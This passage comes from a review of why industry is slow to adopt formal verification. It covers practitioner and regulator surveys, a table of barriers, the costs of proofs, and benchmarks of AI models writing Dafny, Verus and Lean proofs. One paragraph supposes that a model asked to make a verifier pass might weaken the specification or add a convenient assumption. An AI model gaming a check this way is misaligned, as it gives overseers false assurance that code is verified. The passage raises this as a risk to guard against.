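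Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners. All seven found Dezyne hard to learn, especially for complicated algorithms, but they reported fewer defects to hunt for later and agreed that formal methods shorten the time to market. Four said Dezyne scales well. When a component is too big to verify, they split it, and one developer had always managed to reduce the checking time to minutes. They still wanted researchers to work on scale, probably because splitting components takes time.

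The practitioners were less convinced than the experts that formal methods are indispensable. Five of the seven thought engineers can assess the quality of a complex system without them, compared with 42% of the experts in 2020. The sample is too small for the comparison to mean much, but people who like a tool could plausibly still regard it as one option among several.

Verum's managers suggested the interviewees, and one of the researchers works for Verum, so the study was unlikely to include the views of dissatisfied customers. Dezyne does not support timing, probabilities or floating-point numbers. It could check that a robot's software responds to a detected obstacle by braking, but not that it does so within one second. The positive results on scale therefore apply to software that responds to events, and may not apply to navigation or sensing.

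### Robot developers and regulators

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who built autonomous systems or used model-based methods. The data are from 2019. Of the 129 respondents, 110 had relevant experience, and 40% of the respondents came from the space industry. Some questions had only 30 to 40 answers.

Formal methods were rare among the developers surveyed. They wrote requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in any formal notation. Automated analysis of models was the least used method for checking autonomous components, at 3%, compared with 20% for testing in simulation. Only 24% of the systems had gone through certification, and the standards that respondents named were NASA's, a security guide or their own organisation's. Most of these developers therefore had no outside authority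 to satisfy, which removes one obstacle to formal methods but also one reason to use them. They said their hardest problems were the complexity of the system and the uncertainty of its surroundings. Machine learning accounted for only 12% of the components, a figure that must be much higher now. The researchers are repeating the survey.

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the ONR, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Health and Safety Executive, attended a workshop in Manchester on autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler et al., 2025) summarises the evidence that participants expect in an assurance case, including hazard analysis, simulation, physical tests and proof that a human operator can intervene. The case should also state its assumptions and show that the safety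 system is independent of the AI.

The summary does not name formal proof as a type of evidence, although one of the robots discussed at the workshop has a formally verified safety agent. The regulators may not object to proofs, since they asked for a mixture of verification methods, which could include them. But the summary gives developers many reasons to pay for tests and no explicit reason to pay for a proof. Abeywickrama and colleagues merged the answers to keep the participants anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the nuclear regulator, for example, would give proofs more weight than the others would.

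### Barriers by cause

The following table sorts the answers by cause. A dash means that the researchers reported nothing comparable.

| Cause | Davis | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Garavel and colleagues | Brugger and colleagues | Chiari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 27 of 120 comments | Tough for 52% | 71.5% | 19 of 29 people | Hard to learn |
| Cost and upkeep | 5 comments on cost | Upkeep tough for 37% | 26.9% on cost | 10 on cost, 12 on upkeep | Savings reported |
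| Links between tools, and with existing work | 7 comments | Raised by 6 people | 66.9% | Poor fit with workflows | Little disruption, but room to improve |
| Tool quality and trust | Hard to use, qualification uncertain | Main complaint of people planning less use | 66.9% | 13 on immature tools, 9 on black boxes | Some difficulty of use |
| Scale | 7 comments | Tough for 67% | – | 16 on slow tools | Manageable by splitting |
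| Acceptance by authorities | 7 comments | – | 46.9% | – | – |
| Weak commercial reasons | 7 comments on no visible advantage over testing | Raised by 7 people | 36.9% on poor marketing | 6 on persuading others | – |

Every study finds a shortage of skills, regardless of tool, country or year. Complaints about the tools are almost as common. Opinions differ on how well the methods scale, apparently because some designs are easier to split into parts than others. The inspection rover's hot-spot proof stalled on larger grids even though the team had divided the rover into components.

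Only the studies by Davis and by Garavel and colleagues found that acceptance by authorities was a common worry. Brugger and colleagues' interviewees did not raise it, but they worked mostly on cryptography, security and systems code, which seldom need an authority's approval. Their silence is no reason to think that aircraft or nuclear developers have stopped worrying about it.

For toolchains, poor links between tools are probably the most serious technical barrier. Davis observed in 2013 that most research money went into making tools more powerful, while their outdated interfaces and missing connections went unfunded. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, an abstract of the same work, lists better integration among the top three remedies. The problem remained in 2026, when a team looking for tools to use on an existing defence project complained of incomplete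 documentation and of terms that change meaning between tools (*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*). This makes results hard to compare, and an assurance case that combines several tools depends on comparing them.

Several commercial developers have also failed to keep their formal tools going, partly because they have few customers, according to a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security cited by Chiari and colleagues. A company that must support an aircraft for thirty years has good reason to hesitate before relying on such a tool.

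### What a proof costs

Published figures on the effort of verification are scarce, and the best-known one comes from an extreme case. The seL4 proof took about 1.1 person-years per thousand lines of code, more than five times the effort of writing the kernel. Few companies would spend this much effort on a whole robot, although some might for a small part on which everything else depends. Twenty-two of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed said that the decision to verify depends on how critical the software is.

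Other kinds of formal work cost far less. The dressing-robot team formalised about three requirements per working day, but had not yet proved anything. Costs also fall with repeated use, as Dassault found with its flight-control software. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite evidence that later uses of a method can be up to ten times cheaper than the first.

The work of updating proofs can determine whether verification ever saves time overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose a proof takes 50 days for a product's first release and 10 days for each later one, and replaces 20 days of testing per release. After four releases, the company has spent 80 days on proofs and saved 80 days of testing, so it breaks even. If frequent code changes raise the upkeep to 20 days per release, it never breaks even. The example shows why the interviewees in 2025 cared so much about whether code was stable.

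In the 2020 survey, 58.5% of the experts thought that formal methods pay off in the medium and long term, and 15.4% thought that they pay off immediately. In an earlier survey of 62 industrial projects, which Chiari and colleagues describe, many participants believed that reduced testing and repair had saved them time and money. Measured savings are harder to find. Chiari and colleagues mention a cost-benefit analysis for railway communications, but it relies on theoretical estimates, and they urge companies to publish real figures.

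### Does AI remove the skills barrier?

Eight of the 29 people interviewed in 2025 hoped that AI would write specifications and proofs for them. AI models now write long proofs that a computer can check, so at least part of that hope has come true.

Most of the published success rates for verified programs come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). "Vericoding" means generating a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark covers Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and Lean (a proof assistant). It also includes DafnyBench, an easier test in which a model receives a finished program without the hints Dafny needs and must restore enough of them for the proof to succeed.

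| Task | Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore missing hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Write program and proof (Verina problems) | Dafny | 76.4% | 87.3% |
| Write program and proof (Verina problems) | Verus | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Write program and proof (FVAPPS problems) | Lean | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The rise from 68% to 96% that Tegmark reports appears to refer to DafnyBench, and it overstates the progress of any one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 68% was the best result in the original study, while 96% combines the successes of several newer models. The best single-model result rose from about 68% to about 89%, still a large improvement. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would almost certainly do better.

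Success depended heavily on the language. On the Verina problems, the best result in Dafny was more than twice the best in Verus. Adding an English description to the formal specification didn't help the models, and the best scores fell slightly in both languages.

AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs because a sound checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can try again overnight at little cost. AI should also help with proof upkeep. In the invented example, if AI cut the first proof from 50 days to 20 and the upkeep from 10 days to 5, the company would break even on the first release instead of the fourth.

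Repairing a proof in a real project is harder than the DafnyBench task, however. Every program in DafnyBench is known to have a proof, because the researchers started with verified programs and removed the hints. When programmers change working code, they may introduce a bug, and then no proof exists. A model told to make the verifier pass might weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption. DafnyBench requires the model to preserve the specification, and a company would need to enforce the same rule. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also notes that the benchmark does not fully test repairing specifications or proofs in a large codebase.

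Deciding what to prove is harder, and even if AI could supply a perfect proof each time, someone who understands vehicles would still have to notice errors in the specification. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that calculates a vehicle's stopping distance at speeds up to 50 m/s, and specifies only that the answer must never be negative. A program that always returns zero meets this specification, but the vehicle would brake too late. The engineer might then require the answer to be at least the true stopping distance, which is 275 metres at top speed. A program that always returns 275 meets that requirement, but the vehicle would brake for anything within 275 metres even at walking pace. The specification also needs an upper limit on the answer.

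AI can also draft specifications. As part of a method for certifying drone software, Zrelli (2025), in *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software*, built a dataset for training language models to translate English requirements into temporal logic. Zrelli scored translations by whether they matched a reference formula exactly and by whether they had the same meaning. The second measure is fairer because different formulas can both be correct. For example, one might state that a drone stays outside a restricted zone on every possible path, and another that no possible path enters the zone. But neither measure checks the English requirement itself, so a translation with full marks can still be dangerous if the requirement names the wrong zone.

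Error rates matter more in translating requirements than in proof, because no checker can catch a valid formula that means the wrong thing. At the 13% error rate in Bloomfield's translation test, about four of the inspection rover's 28 requirements would be mistranslated, though short technical requirements may be easier to translate than general claims. Reviewing 28 formulas is much less work than writing them, but the reviewer must read temporal logic well enough to distinguish "if" from "whenever".

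AI therefore removes much of the skills barrier for people who already know what they want to prove. It helps less when a company has nobody who can judge a specification. It also does not answer the authority's questions. DO-333 requires the developer to justify every assumption, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and the regulators in Manchester wanted tests and human oversight that no proof can replace. Making proofs easier to produce may even create a new shortage of people with the time and knowledge to review what the proofs are about.

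### Opinions and measured effects

All the surveys and interviews record what people believe is holding formal methods back. Respondents usually like formal methods and may be too ready to blame a lack of training, since it is easier to believe that managers do not understand a method than that they understand it and have decided it is not worth the money. The Dezyne users give some reason to doubt the training explanation, because they found the tool hard to learn and still used it, apparently to save themselves trouble later. A steep learning curve may therefore matter less when the benefit is clear.

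Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that respondents planned to use formal methods more in every listed area of industry, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether they had done so. In 2013, 58% of the people Davis interviewed said their organisations' use had increased over the previous five years, but nobody checked this against project records.

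To test the skills barrier, researchers could train engineers at some companies and not at similar ones, then count how many projects used formal methods two years later. To test the effect of AI, they could compare the hours that teams spend on specifications, proofs and reviews with and without it, and count the mistakes that remain. Interviews with companies that tried formal methods and gave them up would also help, because these companies are likely to know which barriers were decisive. A sample drawn from conference speakers or a vendor's customer list will mostly miss them.
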